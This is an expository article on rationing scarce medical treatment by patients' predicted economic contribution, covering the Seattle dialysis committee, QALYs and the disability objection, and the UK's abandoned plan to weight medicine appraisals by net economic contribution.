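# Using AI to ration medical treatment by patients' predicted economic contribution

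## Scarce treatment and the ways of choosing who receives it

In medicine, rationing means deciding who receives a treatment when not everyone who could benefit can have it. Hospitals, insurers and governments ration by many rules, most of them based on the patient's illness. Ranking by contribution instead gives patients priority according to their predicted future economic contribution to society. People who judged patients this way in the past worked from paper files, a few cases at a time. An AI system trained on employment, tax and medical records could attempt the same judgement for every patient in a country.

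In the simplest case, a hospital can pay for one more course of an expensive treatment this year, and two patients need it. They are the same age, equally ill and equally likely to recover, and both will die without it. One is a highly paid engineer, and the other gave up paid work to look after a disabled brother. An AI system forecasts what each will earn over the next twenty years, and the hospital treats the engineer because the engineer's forecast is higher.

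No health system has been documented ranking individual patients by AI-predicted productivity. Lavazza and Garasic (2022), in *What if some patients are more “important” than others?*, ask whether heads of state, scientists and other prominent people should have priority in intensive care. They observe that triage protocols, the rules hospitals use to sort patients in a crisis, leave out social utility, and they mention AI only as something that might one day make judgements of it more precise. They also describe a group of researchers who designed an algorithm to allocate ventilators for the greatest total good. That group declined to endorse priority by social worth, which they considered complex to assess, open to abuse and hard to enforce fairly.

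Algorithms already help allocate kidneys. Quartz's *How AI changed organ donation in the US* (2018) describes software that matches living donors with patients mainly on biological fit, but also considers time on the waiting list, age and whether the patient once donated an organ. A human committee chose those criteria, and Quartz does not list earnings among them.

### Why rationing happens, and at what level

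Some treatments are scarce because their supply is physically limited. More money would ease many shortages, but the number of transplants depends on how many organs people donate, as Johnson (2019) points out in *What should be the role of social value in organ allocation decisions?* Other treatments are scarce because of their price. Krütli, Rosemann and colleagues (2016), in *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources*, give the examples of sofosbuvir, which cures hepatitis C, and Myozyme, a drug for the rare Pompe disease. A health system could buy more of either, but only with money that would otherwise pay for something else. A larger budget does not end the problem, because health care can absorb any dollar it receives, as the health economist Uwe Reinhardt put it in a remark that Sanford (2010) quotes with approval in *What Scribner Wrought*.

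Rationing happens at three levels. A government or insurer decides which treatments to fund. Someone then decides which groups of patients qualify for a funded treatment, for instance by setting an age limit or a required stage of disease. Finally, someone chooses which individual to treat first. Researchers often call the levels macro, meso and micro, but they define them differently. *Rationing is a reality in rural physiotherapy* uses the terms for national budgets, local priorities and clinicians' decisions, and notes that choices at higher levels often limit those below.

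Decision-makers closer to the patient are more likely to know who will lose out. Segal's *Can algorithms make the rationing of care more equitable and just?* separates decisions about statistical lives from decisions about identified ones. A ministry that refuses to fund a drug will shorten some lives without knowing whose, whereas a doctor with one bed and two patients knows which patient will go without.

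Economic contribution is already a factor at the first level. Some evaluations of new treatments count productivity costs, the output lost when people are ill, disabled or dead, and a 2013 British plan would have included patients' net economic contribution in the health service's assessments of new medicines. These figures are averages across everyone with a disease, so once the service funds a drug, a pensioner with that disease has the same claim to it as a banker. The scenario moves the calculation from the first level to the third, where it is made for one person and used to decide that person's treatment.

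### The usual criteria

Allocating by urgency means treating the sickest patient first. Segal explains that doctors allocate livers for transplant this way, using a score that estimates each patient's risk of dying within three months. In *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) point out that this rule ignores how the patient will do afterwards, so a scarce organ can go to someone who gains little from it.

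Choosing by expected medical benefit corrects for that by favouring the patient who would gain the most in chance of survival or years of life. Rescue teams do this in disasters when they pass over people whom treatment probably cannot save. Health economists often measure the gain in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count a year in full health as one and a year in worse health as less than one.

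Kidneys from dead donors have traditionally gone to those who have waited longest. Persad and colleagues reject this seemingly neutral rule because well-off people hear about treatments sooner, travel more easily and can queue without losing wages. They prefer a lottery, which gives everyone the same chance and is hard to corrupt. Governments have used lotteries to draft soldiers and distribute vaccines. But a lottery used alone would choose at random between a patient who could gain forty years and one who could gain four months.

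The remaining criterion is social value, which means a patient's usefulness to other people through work, care, taxes or skills, not the worth of the patient's own life. A committee in Seattle used it in the 1960s to choose patients for kidney treatment.

Real systems combine criteria. The Swiss organ allocation rules that Krütli and colleagues summarise rank patients first by urgency and then by expected benefit, and use waiting time only to break ties. The engineer and the carer in the scenario are tied on urgency and expected benefit, and the earnings forecast breaks the tie, as waiting time would in Switzerland.

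If the forecast is used only to break ties, its influence depends on how often patients tie, and therefore on how broadly a tie is defined. Johnson, who argues for adding social value to organ allocation, notes that if waiting time counts first, social value would almost never matter, because two patients hardly ever join a list at the same moment. He therefore prefers to drop waiting time and treat as equally urgent all patients who will die before another organ is likely to arrive. British surgeons were transplanting about one heart every two days at the time, so a patient with hours to live and a patient with nearly two days would compete on their value to society.

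### Three meanings of social value

Writers on rationing use the phrase for three different reasons to favour a patient. One is that the patient has a skill the emergency calls for. During an influenza pandemic, a worker who makes the vaccine may get it early because that worker's health protects other people's lives. Plans that put nurses and doctors near the front rest on the same reasoning. Persad and colleagues call this instrumental value and tie it closely to the shortage at hand. They remark that funeral directors might be essential to public health in a pandemic but have no such claim during a shortage of intensive-care beds.

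Rewarding past service means giving patients priority for what they have already done. Someone who donated a kidney years ago and now needs one has a claim based on that sacrifice, whatever they do next, and American kidney-matching software gives such donors priority.

The scenario is based on general economic contribution, which covers everything a person is likely to produce, whether or not it relates to the shortage. The engineer has no skill that would make the treatment less scarce and has made no sacrifice that the hospital ought to reward. One engineer's taxes would not supply the missing course of treatment, although a defender can answer that high earners pay the taxes that buy treatment. Support for one kind of social value is therefore little reason to support another. Persad and colleagues accept instrumental value only in some public health emergencies, and reward for past service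 only for irreplaceable people who have suffered serious losses.

### The Seattle dialysis committee

Until 1960, permanent kidney failure killed everyone who had it. Dialysis machines could clean the blood, but each connection destroyed an artery and a vein, so each patient could have only a few sessions. Belding Scribner, a kidney specialist at the University of Washington, solved this problem with a U-shaped Teflon tube that stayed in the patient's arm. The Seattle Artificial Kidney Center opened in January 1962 with three machines, enough for about nine patients by Sanford's account. Treatment cost $15,000 per patient a year, according to Alexander (1962), whose article in *Life* magazine made the centre's selection committee famous.

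The county medical society had appointed the committee's seven unpaid, anonymous members: a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon. *God Panels and the History of Hemodialysis in America* (Ross, 2012) lists physicians and nurses among the members, but Alexander interviewed all seven at the time, so her account is safer to rely on. Doctors screened the applicants first, and on the doctors' advice the committee turned away all children and everyone over 45. It then considered only residents of Washington State, whose taxes had helped to pay for the research.

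The members set out to weigh each remaining candidate's age, sex, marital status, number of dependants, income, net worth, emotional stability, education, occupation, past performance and future potential. They knew the patients only by number. Most of their information came from the patient's own doctor, and the state official complained that a doctor who feared a refusal was in no position to ask the questions the committee wanted answered.

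Alexander reconstructed one meeting from the members' memories. Five candidates were being considered for two treatment places: a housewife from Walla Walla, a chemist, an accountant, a small businessman and an aircraft worker with six children. Two of them had only a couple of weeks to live, but the medical director told the committee to treat all five as equally urgent because none could survive until another centre opened. The housewife on the committee said that if they wanted the greatest potential service to society, they should consider the chemist and the accountant, who had the best education. The banker, in lines that Quartz reprints, said the committee could rule out both men on economic grounds because they had substantial savings. The lawyer added that their families would not become a burden on society. The state official objected that this penalised people for planning ahead.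 The committee chose the aircraft worker and the businessman.

The chemist was expected to produce more if he lived, but the death of the father of six was expected to cost the public more. The members had no rule for choosing between these two economic calculations, and Alexander concluded drily that a candidate would do well to have many children, throw away his money and fall ill when few others were applying. A system that ranks patients by predicted earnings settles the conflict in advance by leaving out what each patient's death would cost the public.

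Ross writes that anticipated contribution to society was the committee's primary criterion, but the interviews suggest that members gave weight to different things. The lawyer believed in principle that contribution should decide who was treated, but doubted that he would put a great symphony ahead of the needs of a woman with six children. The labour leader said that a man's job, education and wealth meant nothing to him, and looked for will power. The minister tended to favour parents of young children.

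The general rules excluded far more people than these comparisons did. Alexander reports that only about one in fifty of those dying of kidney disease was medically suitable. Christopher Blagg, a former director of the centre, estimates in University of Washington Magazine's *UW dialysis innovation remains a life-saving loophole* that the committee considered 80 medically suitable cases between 1962 and 1967 and refused 20. The cost of treatment excluded others. Sanford describes a 1965 television documentary in which patients had to guarantee $10,000 a year for three years, and a war veteran withdrew because he would not take charity from his neighbours.

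In a 1967 law review article, David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier accused the committee of measuring people by middle-class suburban values. The Pacific Northwest, they wrote, was no place for "a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys", a reference to the solitary nineteenth-century writer who went to jail rather than pay a tax. They did not know which selection method was best, but they preferred any of the alternatives to ad hoc comparisons of social worth. *Questions of Life and Death*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that later scrutiny found middle-aged, middle-class white men had the best chance of selection. John Darrah, the minister, told the newspaper that the members were never conscious of such a bias, but that a committee with their makeup would naturally tend that way.

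Dialysis centres outside Seattle also judged patients partly by their social utility. Johnson cites an estimate that 42 per cent of all centres did so at the time. According to *Harveian Oration 2025*, a lecture on the history of kidney medicine, the London dialysis pioneer Stanley Shaldon thought the best candidates had a stable marriage, their own home, private transport and enough income.

By 1971 state funds, private insurance and donations covered every medically eligible patient whom doctors referred to the centre, so the committee stopped selecting patients. In October 1972 President Nixon signed a law that extended Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, to most Americans with permanent kidney failure. Congress had moved both the decision and the cost up to the first level. Sanford puts the programme's cost at $229 million in 1974 and $23.9 billion in 2007.

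Where money remained short, programmes still had to choose among patients. *Use of the ‘Accountability for Reasonableness’ Approach to Improve Fairness* describes the guidelines of a public dialysis programme in South Africa's Western Cape, which sorts patients into three categories by medical and social factors. Unlike Seattle's committee, the programme publishes its method and hears appeals.

### What worries people about the scenario

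Refusing a patient because another is more useful seems to imply that the refused patient's life is worth less, although Johnson replies that such a ranking compares people's contributions, not the value of their lives. The forecast of a patient's contribution may also be wrong. Ross reports that 71 per cent of working-age Americans on dialysis had no job, which is hard to reconcile with the early hope that treatment would return patients to productive life. If the criteria are hidden, neither patients nor voters can dispute them. Segal counts this in favour of algorithms, because a programmed rule can be published, while doctors' private judgements mostly are not. Finally, a patient may have no way to contest a refusal. The Seattle committee met an applicant only once, in 1963, when a middle-aged Asian American man it had rejected as too old came to a meeting with his lawyer. The members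 were shaken, and they bent their rule to accept him.

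## Quality-adjusted life years and the objection from disability and age

A health system can avoid judging patients' usefulness by comparing treatments on the health they produce. The usual unit is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), in which a year of poor health counts for less than a healthy one. A QALY leaves out the patient's income, taxes and dependants. Advocates for disabled and older people still object to it, because it can make saving one person's life count for less than saving another's. Critics make much the same complaint about ranking patients by economic contribution.

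### How a year of life gets its weight

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) appraises new medicines for England's National Health Service (NHS). It prefers to measure adults' health with a questionnaire called the EQ-5D, in which patients rate their problems with mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The current version offers five answers to each question, from no problems to extreme problems, which makes 3,125 possible states of health.

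Researchers turn each health state into a number with a scoring table called a value set. As ISPOR's *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026) explains, full health scores 1, a state equivalent to death scores 0, and the table subtracts an amount for each problem. For a person with moderate pain and some difficulty with usual activities, the British table from the 1990s subtracted 0.123 for the pain, 0.036 for the activities and 0.081 for being in less than full health at all, which left a weight of 0.76.

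The weights come from the general public's preferences. The newest British table, from *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2026), is based on interviews with 1,200 adults using a method called time trade-off. The interviewer describes a state of poor health and asks the participant to imagine living in it for, say, ten years. The interviewer then offers a shorter life in full health and varies its length until the participant finds the two lives equally good. The weight is the shorter time divided by the longer one, so a participant who settles on six healthy years gives the state a weight of 0.6.

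Each participant valued ten states, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate weights for the thousands of states that nobody had valued. States that people consider worse than being dead get weights below zero. Rowen and colleagues put the worst state at −0.567. *Valuing health-related quality of life* (Devlin, Shah and colleagues, 2018) reports that more than a third of all states in the 1990s table were below zero. By that arithmetic, keeping someone alive in such a state reduces total health.

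Work affects the calculation only through the question about usual activities, for which NICE lists work, study and housework as examples. A patient whose illness interferes with a job therefore gets a lower weight, but the questionnaire has no question about what the job pays or who benefits from it. The engineer and the carer in the opening case would get the same weight if they gave the same answers, and the same number of QALYs if they also lived equally long.

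When a treatment makes a substantial difference to the people who look after a patient, NICE's committees can also count the change in those people's quality of life. They rarely do so. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) cites a review that found the option used in 25 medicine appraisals up to 2022, or 4 per cent of the total. It would not obviously help the carer in this case, because the carer is the patient. A standard QALY does not record what the disabled brother would lose.

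### A worked example

An analyst calculates QALYs by multiplying the years spent in each state by that state's weight and adding up the results. In an invented example, patients with a fatal lung disease live for four years at a weight of 0.5 with current care, which makes 2 QALYs. With a new drug, they live for six years at 0.7, which makes 4.2. The drug therefore adds 2.2 QALYs per patient, partly from longer life and partly from better health.

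Suppose that the drug costs £70,400 more per patient than current care. Dividing by 2.2 gives £32,000 per QALY. (A real appraisal would also discount future costs and benefits, counting them for less than immediate ones.)

NICE compares this figure with its cost-effectiveness threshold, the highest cost per QALY at which the health system will normally fund a treatment. Since April 2026, the threshold range has been £25,000 to £35,000. According to DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026), committees using the earlier range of £20,000 to £30,000 normally recommended drugs below the lower figure and judged those above the upper figure not cost-effective. For drugs in between, they also considered factors such as uncertainty in the evidence. At £32,000, the lung drug would have failed under the old range, but it falls within the new one, so a committee that trusted the evidence could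 recommend it.

### Who sets the threshold, and why it rose

The government, not NICE, raised the threshold. Ministers announced the increase on 1 December 2025 but had no legal power to impose it, so in March 2026 they amended NICE's regulations to give themselves that power. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) reports that 76 per cent of the 203 people and organisations who answered its consultation opposed also freeing NICE from having to consult the public when ministers direct it. Many respondents feared political interference. The department replied that the threshold determines how much of the health budget goes to new treatments, and that an elected government should decide this.

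The reasons for the increase were largely commercial. In slides for its board, NICE (2025) attributed the change to an economic deal with the United States and to Britain's industrial strategy, and said the aim was to support the pharmaceutical sector while preserving patients' access to medicines. *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative* (Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues, 2026) describes intense pressure from the American government, which threatened retaliatory trade measures, and warnings from drug companies that they would invest elsewhere.

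The effect on approvals is modest. NICE already recommended 91 per cent of the medicines it evaluated, about 70 a year, and expects the higher threshold to add three to five a year.

Health economists Vallejo-Torres and colleagues object that the money will come out of other patients' care. They cite estimates that existing NHS services produce an extra QALY for about £13,000. If that is right, the £70,400 that buys 2.2 QALYs from the lung drug would buy about 5.4 elsewhere in the NHS. Ministers can easily overlook this loss because nobody can identify the patients who bear it.

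A national economic interest has therefore changed how much the NHS will pay for health, but not whose health counts. Some respondents to the consultation wanted ministers to be able to make NICE consider the wider economy in its appraisals. The department refused and left that choice to NICE. Adding patients' economic contribution to their QALYs would be a separate and much larger step.

### Fewer QALYs for the same years

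Suppose a treatment costs £480,000 per person and gives twenty more years of life to people who would otherwise die at once. One group will spend those years in full health. The other group has a long-standing disability that the treatment does not affect, and the scoring table gives their state a weight of 0.6. Saving a person in the healthy group yields 20 QALYs at £24,000 each, just below NICE's range, while saving a person in the disabled group yields 12 QALYs at £40,000 each, above the range. Only the healthy group's treatment would normally get funding, even though both groups gain the same number of years at the same price.

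Older patients lose out for the simpler reason that they have fewer years to gain. If the treatment gives a 75-year-old ten years in full health, each QALY costs £48,000. If it gives a 35-year-old forty such years, each QALY costs £12,000.

Defenders of NICE's practice reply that it appraises treatments, not people. Once NICE has approved a heart operation, a blind patient can have it on the same terms as a sighted one, even though the blind patient's extra years would carry a lower weight. Age also doesn't always count against a treatment. In *Cost-Effectiveness and the Avoidance of Discrimination in Healthcare*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2022) repeats an example from two of NICE's leaders, in which an osteoporosis treatment is better value at 70 than at 50 because older patients run a higher risk of complications.

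This defence is sound for the blind heart patient, whose disability has little effect on the average. It is much weaker when the disease itself causes the disability, since nearly everyone who needs the drug then has a low weight. It would fail altogether if an AI system calculated QALYs for each patient and ranked patients by the result. The blind patient's weight would then count directly against that patient, even if the system had no data on anyone's earnings.

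Some critics object to the quality weights because the members of the public who set them mostly rate health states they have never lived in, and may overestimate how bad a disability is. Better weights would shrink the gap between disabled and non-disabled patients, but would close it only if every disability scored 1. Lippert-Rasmussen sets this criticism aside because it cannot show that rationing with unbiased weights would be discriminatory.

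Scoring life with any disability at 1 creates a different problem, because a cure would then be worth no QALYs, and a health system that follows the figures would not pay for it. At a weight of 0.6, a cure is worth 0.4 QALYs a year. Any scale that assigns value to improving poor health must assign less value to prolonging life in poor health than in full health. The philosophers Tyler John, Joseph Millum and David Wasserman call this the QALY trap.

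The new British scoring table, which NICE adopted on 27 August 2026, eases one side of this problem and worsens the other. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, published by the British health economics institute OHE, explains that the table's weights are higher on average and span a narrower range. An extra year in imperfect health therefore counts for more than before, and relief from symptoms often counts for less. When researchers recalculated 39 past decisions for NICE, the median cost per QALY fell by 12 per cent for cancer medicines. It rose by 59 per cent for medicines for other conditions that improve quality of life without extending life, such as treatments for migraine and ulcerative colitis.

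The larger figure comes from only eleven results, and NICE warns against generalising from it. But NICE also accepted that the change was likely to have a "disproportionate adverse impact" on some disabled people, and multiple sclerosis is among the conditions it lists. It adopted the table anyway because it considers it a more accurate record of what the public values. NICE expects little effect on access, since a small price cut can bring many of these medicines back within the threshold. Lamb (2026), writing for the drug industry's trade association in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, is less confident and says patients could lose access to some medicines.

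### Double jeopardy

The philosopher John Harris gave the best-known version of the disability objection in *QALYfying the Value of Life* (1987). A person who becomes disabled has suffered one misfortune. Because the disability lowers the weight of each of their remaining years, a health system that maximises QALYs gives them low priority for life-saving treatment, and so imposes a second, worse misfortune because of the first. Harris called this double jeopardy. He held that everyone who wants to go on living has an equal claim to be saved, however long or healthy the rest of their life will be.

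Peter Singer, John McKie, Helga Kuhse and Jeff Richardson replied in *Double Jeopardy and the Use of QALYs in Health Care Allocation* (1995) by asking what rule people would choose without knowing whether they would be disabled. They argued that a self-interested person in that position would want the rule that gives the best prospects overall, which is to save whoever has more to gain.

Suppose that the hospital can save only one of two patients, one from each group above, and you are equally likely to be either. You can expect 10 QALYs (half of 20) if it always saves the patient in full health, 6 if it always saves the disabled patient, and 8 if it tosses a coin. On this reasoning, the disabled patient cannot complain of unfairness, because they would have agreed beforehand to a rule of saving the patient in full health.

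The reply depends on how much risk people would accept. The rule that yields 10 QALYs on average gives the disabled patient no chance of treatment, whereas the coin toss gives both patients an even chance. A cautious person might give up two expected QALYs for that protection, particularly since disability, unlike the outcome of a bet, is often already known. The reply also assumes that the disabled patient stands to lose 12 QALYs, whereas Harris would say that each patient stands to lose everything.

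Lippert-Rasmussen argues that no single meaning of "discrimination" makes it both unjust and an unavoidable result of cost-effective rationing. But he doubts that a just health system has to maximise QALYs, since many of the reasons against distributing other goods to maximise benefit apply to health care too. If he is right, a health system could decline to maximise QALYs without first proving that doing so is discriminatory.

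### Repairs and their costs

Economists and philosophers have proposed several ways to change the calculation. The table applies two of them to the £480,000 treatment that gives each patient twenty years.

| Measure | Patients in full health (weight 1.0) | Disabled patients (weight 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard QALYs | 20, at £24,000 each | 12, at £40,000 each |
| QALYs with a severity weight of 1.7 | 34, at £14,100 each | 20.4, at £23,500 each |
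| Equal-value life years | 20, at £24,000 each | 20, at £24,000 each |

**Severity weights.** Since 2022, NICE has given extra weight to QALYs gained from treatments for severe conditions. It measures severity by how many future QALYs patients with the condition will lose compared with people in the general population without it. NICE multiplies the QALYs gained by 1.2 if that loss is at least 12 but less than 18, and by 1.7 if it is 18 or more. Because an older patient may not have 12 QALYs left to lose, a treatment can also qualify if patients lose a large enough proportion of the QALYs they would otherwise have had.

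In the example, the weight brings the cost per QALY of the disabled patients' treatment below NICE's range, so the treatment would probably get funding. But both groups face immediate death, so both get the same weight, and treating the disabled patients still counts for only 60 per cent as many QALYs as treating the others. A severity weight can therefore get a treatment funded without helping a disabled patient who is competing with someone else for the last bed.

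The NHS also pays up to 1.7 times as much for the same gain in health, with money that other patients could have used. It is unclear whether the public wants this trade. OHE reports that its research found that NICE's severity weights poorly match people's stated priorities.

**Extra weight for disability or age.** A more direct repair would multiply the disabled patients' QALYs by about 1.67, which turns 12 into 20. Lippert-Rasmussen objects that such weights can rank the worse of two options higher, even when only one person is affected. If someone could receive a large benefit now or a smaller one later in life, after becoming disabled, the smaller benefit may score higher because of the extra weight. He makes the same point about extra weight for old age. Suppose one person can have a vaccine that works for forty years either at birth or at 40. Waiting scores higher, although the person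 would be no better off.

The fair innings argument, which the economist Alan Williams developed in the 1990s, holds that everyone is entitled to a normal span of healthy life, and that people who have had less than their share should take priority over people who have had more. If a normal span is 60 QALYs, a disabled 50-year-old who has always lived at a weight of 0.6 has had 30, while a 50-year-old who has always been healthy has had 50. The disabled patient is further short of 60 and so gets greater priority.

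The argument deliberately puts older patients at a further disadvantage. A healthy 70-year-old already has fewer years to gain, and now also ranks behind both of the 50-year-olds for having had 70 QALYs. The argument does almost nothing for someone who becomes disabled at 69, since most of that person's life was healthy. Its supporters regard this as fair, because everyone who lives long enough passes through every age, while many people never become disabled. The argument doesn't specify how long a normal span is, and a patient's priority can change sharply depending on the length chosen.

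**Equal-value life years** give every added year the same weight, whatever the patient's health. They still count improvements in health during years that the patient would have lived anyway. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American organisation that assesses whether drug prices are reasonable, reports them alongside QALYs. As the table shows (using a weight of 1 for simplicity), they remove the gap between the two groups.

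Equal-value life years have a drawback when treatments differ in the quality of life they provide. Suppose that two drugs each give the same disabled patients twenty more years, but one leaves their quality of life at 0.6 and the other raises it to 0.9. Most patients would want the second drug, which provides 18 QALYs compared with 12 for the first. Both drugs score the same in equal-value life years, so that measure gives no reason to pay more for the better one. The measure also does nothing for older patients, because it equalises the value of each year but not the number of years gained.

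### American limits on QALYs

In the United States, the Affordable Care Act of 2010 limited the use of QALYs in Medicare, which covers older people and some disabled people, by adding section 1182 to the Social Security Act. The section's main provision, quoted in AAFA (2023), bars the government from using a cost per QALY, or a similar measure that discounts the value of a life because of disability, as a threshold for deciding what Medicare covers or pays. It also bars the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, which the 2010 act created to fund comparisons of treatments, from using such a threshold to recommend care. Another part of the section forbids Medicare to use the institute's research in a way that treats extending an elderly person's life as less valuable than extending a younger person's.

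A newer restriction applies beyond Medicare. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 prohibits disability discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, which include most hospitals. The health department (HHS) set out what this means for medicine in *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities* (2024). The rule's section in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Value assessment methods* (2024), bars these organisations from denying or limiting treatment with any measure that "discounts the value of life extension on the basis of disability".

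That wording describes the comparison of 12 QALYs with 20, but it does not ban QALYs outright. A hospital or state programme could still use quality weights to measure relief from pain, and could lawfully count added life in equal-value life years. The wording also does not help an older patient without a disability, who has fewer QALYs to gain only because they have fewer years left.

Both restrictions appear to stand in late 2026. HHS's *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities* proposes changing the 2024 rule, but the changes concern gender identity, not the measurement of life extension. The government still uses QALYs for purposes other than deciding what Medicare covers. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives officials a dollar value per QALY for estimating the costs and benefits of new regulations.

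According to The Hertel Report's *HHS Rule Strengthening Protections Against Disability Discrimination*, the 2024 rule also prohibits doctors from basing treatment decisions on the belief that a disabled patient will be a burden on others. That judgement is not part of a QALY calculation.

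## Turning economic contribution into a priority score

When a health system counts what patients produce and consume, its calculation includes whether they are a burden on others. The UK's Department of Health drew up a detailed method for doing this, which it called "wider societal benefits", and wanted NICE to use it when appraising medicines. The method scored groups of patients with the same disease, not individuals, and NICE never adopted it. But an AI system that ranked patients by contribution would have to take much the same steps, estimating what a patient adds to the economy and then deciding how much health that is worth.

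The plan was part of a reform called value-based pricing, which the health secretary Andrew Lansley announced in 2010. In July 2013 the department asked NICE to give extra weight to treatments for serious illness and to take account of wider societal benefits. Miners, Cairns and Wailoo (2013) reviewed the department's method in *Department of Health proposals for including wider societal benefits*, written for NICE's Decision Support Unit, a group of university researchers who advise NICE. Ministers had already decided that contribution should count, so the review covered only how the department planned to measure it.

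### Production minus consumption

The department measured a patient's net economic contribution as what the patient produces minus what they consume. It reasoned that other people can use whatever a patient produces but doesn't consume, and must supply whatever a patient consumes beyond what they produce.

*Estimating the “wider societal impacts” of health conditions and treatments* (Roberts, 2015) gives an example of the same approach. A patient produces £1,500 worth of resources a month and consumes £1,000, for a net contribution of £500. After treatment, the patient works a little more and needs less care, so production rises to £1,600, consumption falls to £900, and the net contribution rises to £700. If this gain of £200 a month lasts five months, the treatment gets credit for £1,000.

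The amounts are much larger when the illness would otherwise kill the patient, because everything the patient later produces and consumes then counts as an effect of the treatment. Treating a pensioner who consumes £1,000 a month more than they produce would count as a cost of £12,000 for every extra year of life.

The table lists the elements that the department added up and the characteristics it used to estimate each one.

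| Element | Examples | Estimated from |
|---|---|---|
| **Production** | | |
| Paid work | Employment | Age, sex, quality of life |
| Unpaid work | Childcare, care of sick relatives, housework, volunteering | Age, sex, disease, quality of life |
| **Consumption** | | |
| Formal care | Care homes, paid help with daily living | Age, quality of life |
| Informal care | Care by family and friends | Age, sex, disease, quality of life |
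| Private spending | Food, housing, leisure | Age, quality of life |
| Domestic work done for the patient | Cleaning, home help | Age |
| Childcare | Childminders, parents' time | Age, sex |
| Government services | Education, courts, other health care | Age |

For paid work, the department started with the share of working time that people of a given age and quality of life spend working. It multiplied this by the average gross wage for the patient's age and sex, not the patient's own salary, and added 16.4 per cent for employers' overheads.

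Unpaid work was harder to price. The department took the hours from a survey of how people spent their time in 2000 and valued them at the average wage after tax. Parents got credit only for looking after their youngest child, and only during potential working hours. The department assumed that childcare at other times was worth no more to the parent than the next best leisure activity, though the reviewers noted that some parents might disagree.

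The carer in the opening case would do better under this method than under a forecast of earnings, since looking after a disabled brother counts as production. But the carer would get no credit for providing more care than other people, because the method assigns the same average amount of caring to everyone of the same age, sex, disease and quality of life, whether or not they have a relative to look after.

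The department used a dataset of 1,281 diseases, eight age bands and two sexes, or 20,496 cells, to cover any medicine that NICE might appraise. Each cell held its patients' average quality of life and the number of QALYs they lost to the disease. An appraiser would enter the disease, the improvement in quality of life and the QALYs gained into a spreadsheet, which would calculate the change in net contribution.

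### From pounds to a new threshold

The result was a sum of money, but NICE compares treatments in QALYs, so the department converted the money into QALYs at £60,000 each. A drug that raised net contribution by £17,000 would receive an extra 0.28 QALYs. If it also produced one QALY of health, its total would be 1.28. A negative contribution would reduce the total in the same way.

The health department derived the £60,000 per QALY by dividing the Department for Transport's value for preventing a death, about £1.6 million, by the number of QALYs a person saved from a road accident could expect. A lower rate would give economic contribution more influence. At £30,000 per QALY, the same £17,000 is worth 0.57 QALYs. Miners and colleagues found no obvious way to choose the right rate.

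The department also wanted to count what the NHS would give up, because the patients who lose out when money goes to a new drug would have produced and consumed things too. The plan handled this by changing the cost-effectiveness threshold for each new drug:

adjusted threshold = current threshold × (1 + S + C) ÷ (1 + s + c)

S is the extra weight for severity of illness. C is the change in net contribution, converted into QALYs and divided by the QALYs of health the drug produces. The lowercase letters are the same two quantities for the treatments the new drug displaces. Those were averages across all diseases, so they stayed the same from one appraisal to the next.

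The reviewers illustrate the formula with a treatment that costs £50,000 and produces 2 QALYs. Its cost per QALY is £25,000, equal to the threshold they assume.

| | New treatment | Displaced treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | £50,000 | £50,000 |
| QALYs of health | 2 | 2 |
| Severity weight | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Net economic contribution | £12,000 | £30,000 |
| Contribution in QALYs, at £60,000 each | 0.2 | 0.5 |
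| Contribution per QALY of health | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The adjusted threshold is £25,000 × 1.40 ÷ 1.45, or £24,138. The treatment still costs £25,000 per QALY, so it now fails. Its patients are more severely ill than those who would lose out, and treating them benefits the economy, but treating the others would benefit it more. The severity weights partly offset the effect of this difference in economic benefit. Without them, the threshold would be £25,000 × 1.10 ÷ 1.25, or £22,000.

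### Problems with the estimates

Miners and colleagues accepted the principle of subtracting average consumption from average production but criticized the estimates. Several of their criticisms would apply to any system that attempted the same calculation.

The method credited women, the young, the old and the ill with less paid production than healthy middle-aged men. The reviewers asked whether using different wages for men and women would perpetuate unfair pay. Premji and Griffin (2023) updated the calculation with newer data in *Estimating the Wider Societal Impacts of health conditions and treatments*. Employing a man in his forties cost an average of £939 a week, compared with £616 for a woman, who typically earned less per hour and worked fewer paid hours. With about 72 per cent of healthy people that age in work, and a QALY valued at £60,000, the difference would add roughly 0.2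 QALYs to each extra year of a healthy man's life compared with a healthy woman's. Credit for unpaid work would probably close part of this gap.

Better health could also lower a patient's score. The department assumed that healthier people spend more on themselves, and it counted this spending as a loss to everyone else. It also estimated that formal care costs were lowest at a quality of life of 0.7, so a patient who improved from 0.7 to 0.8 would seem to need more care.

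Net contribution leaves out what patients spend on themselves. If a drug lets patients go back to work and they spend everything they earn on themselves, their net contribution doesn't change, so their wages add nothing to the drug's estimated benefit. Most economists would say that the patients are better off for having the money. Miners and colleagues point out that patients are part of society too, but that the method counts only the benefits to their health.

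Using patients' average age caused a more technical problem. Contribution rises and falls over a lifetime, so what a person of average age contributes can be very different from the patients' average contribution. In the reviewers' example, half of a drug's patients are 20 and half are 60, so their average age is 40. If a typical 40-year-old contributes £1,700 a month, an analyst who used the average age would credit each patient with £1,700. But if a 20-year-old contributes −£1,200 a month and a 60-year-old contributes £800, the true average is −£200.

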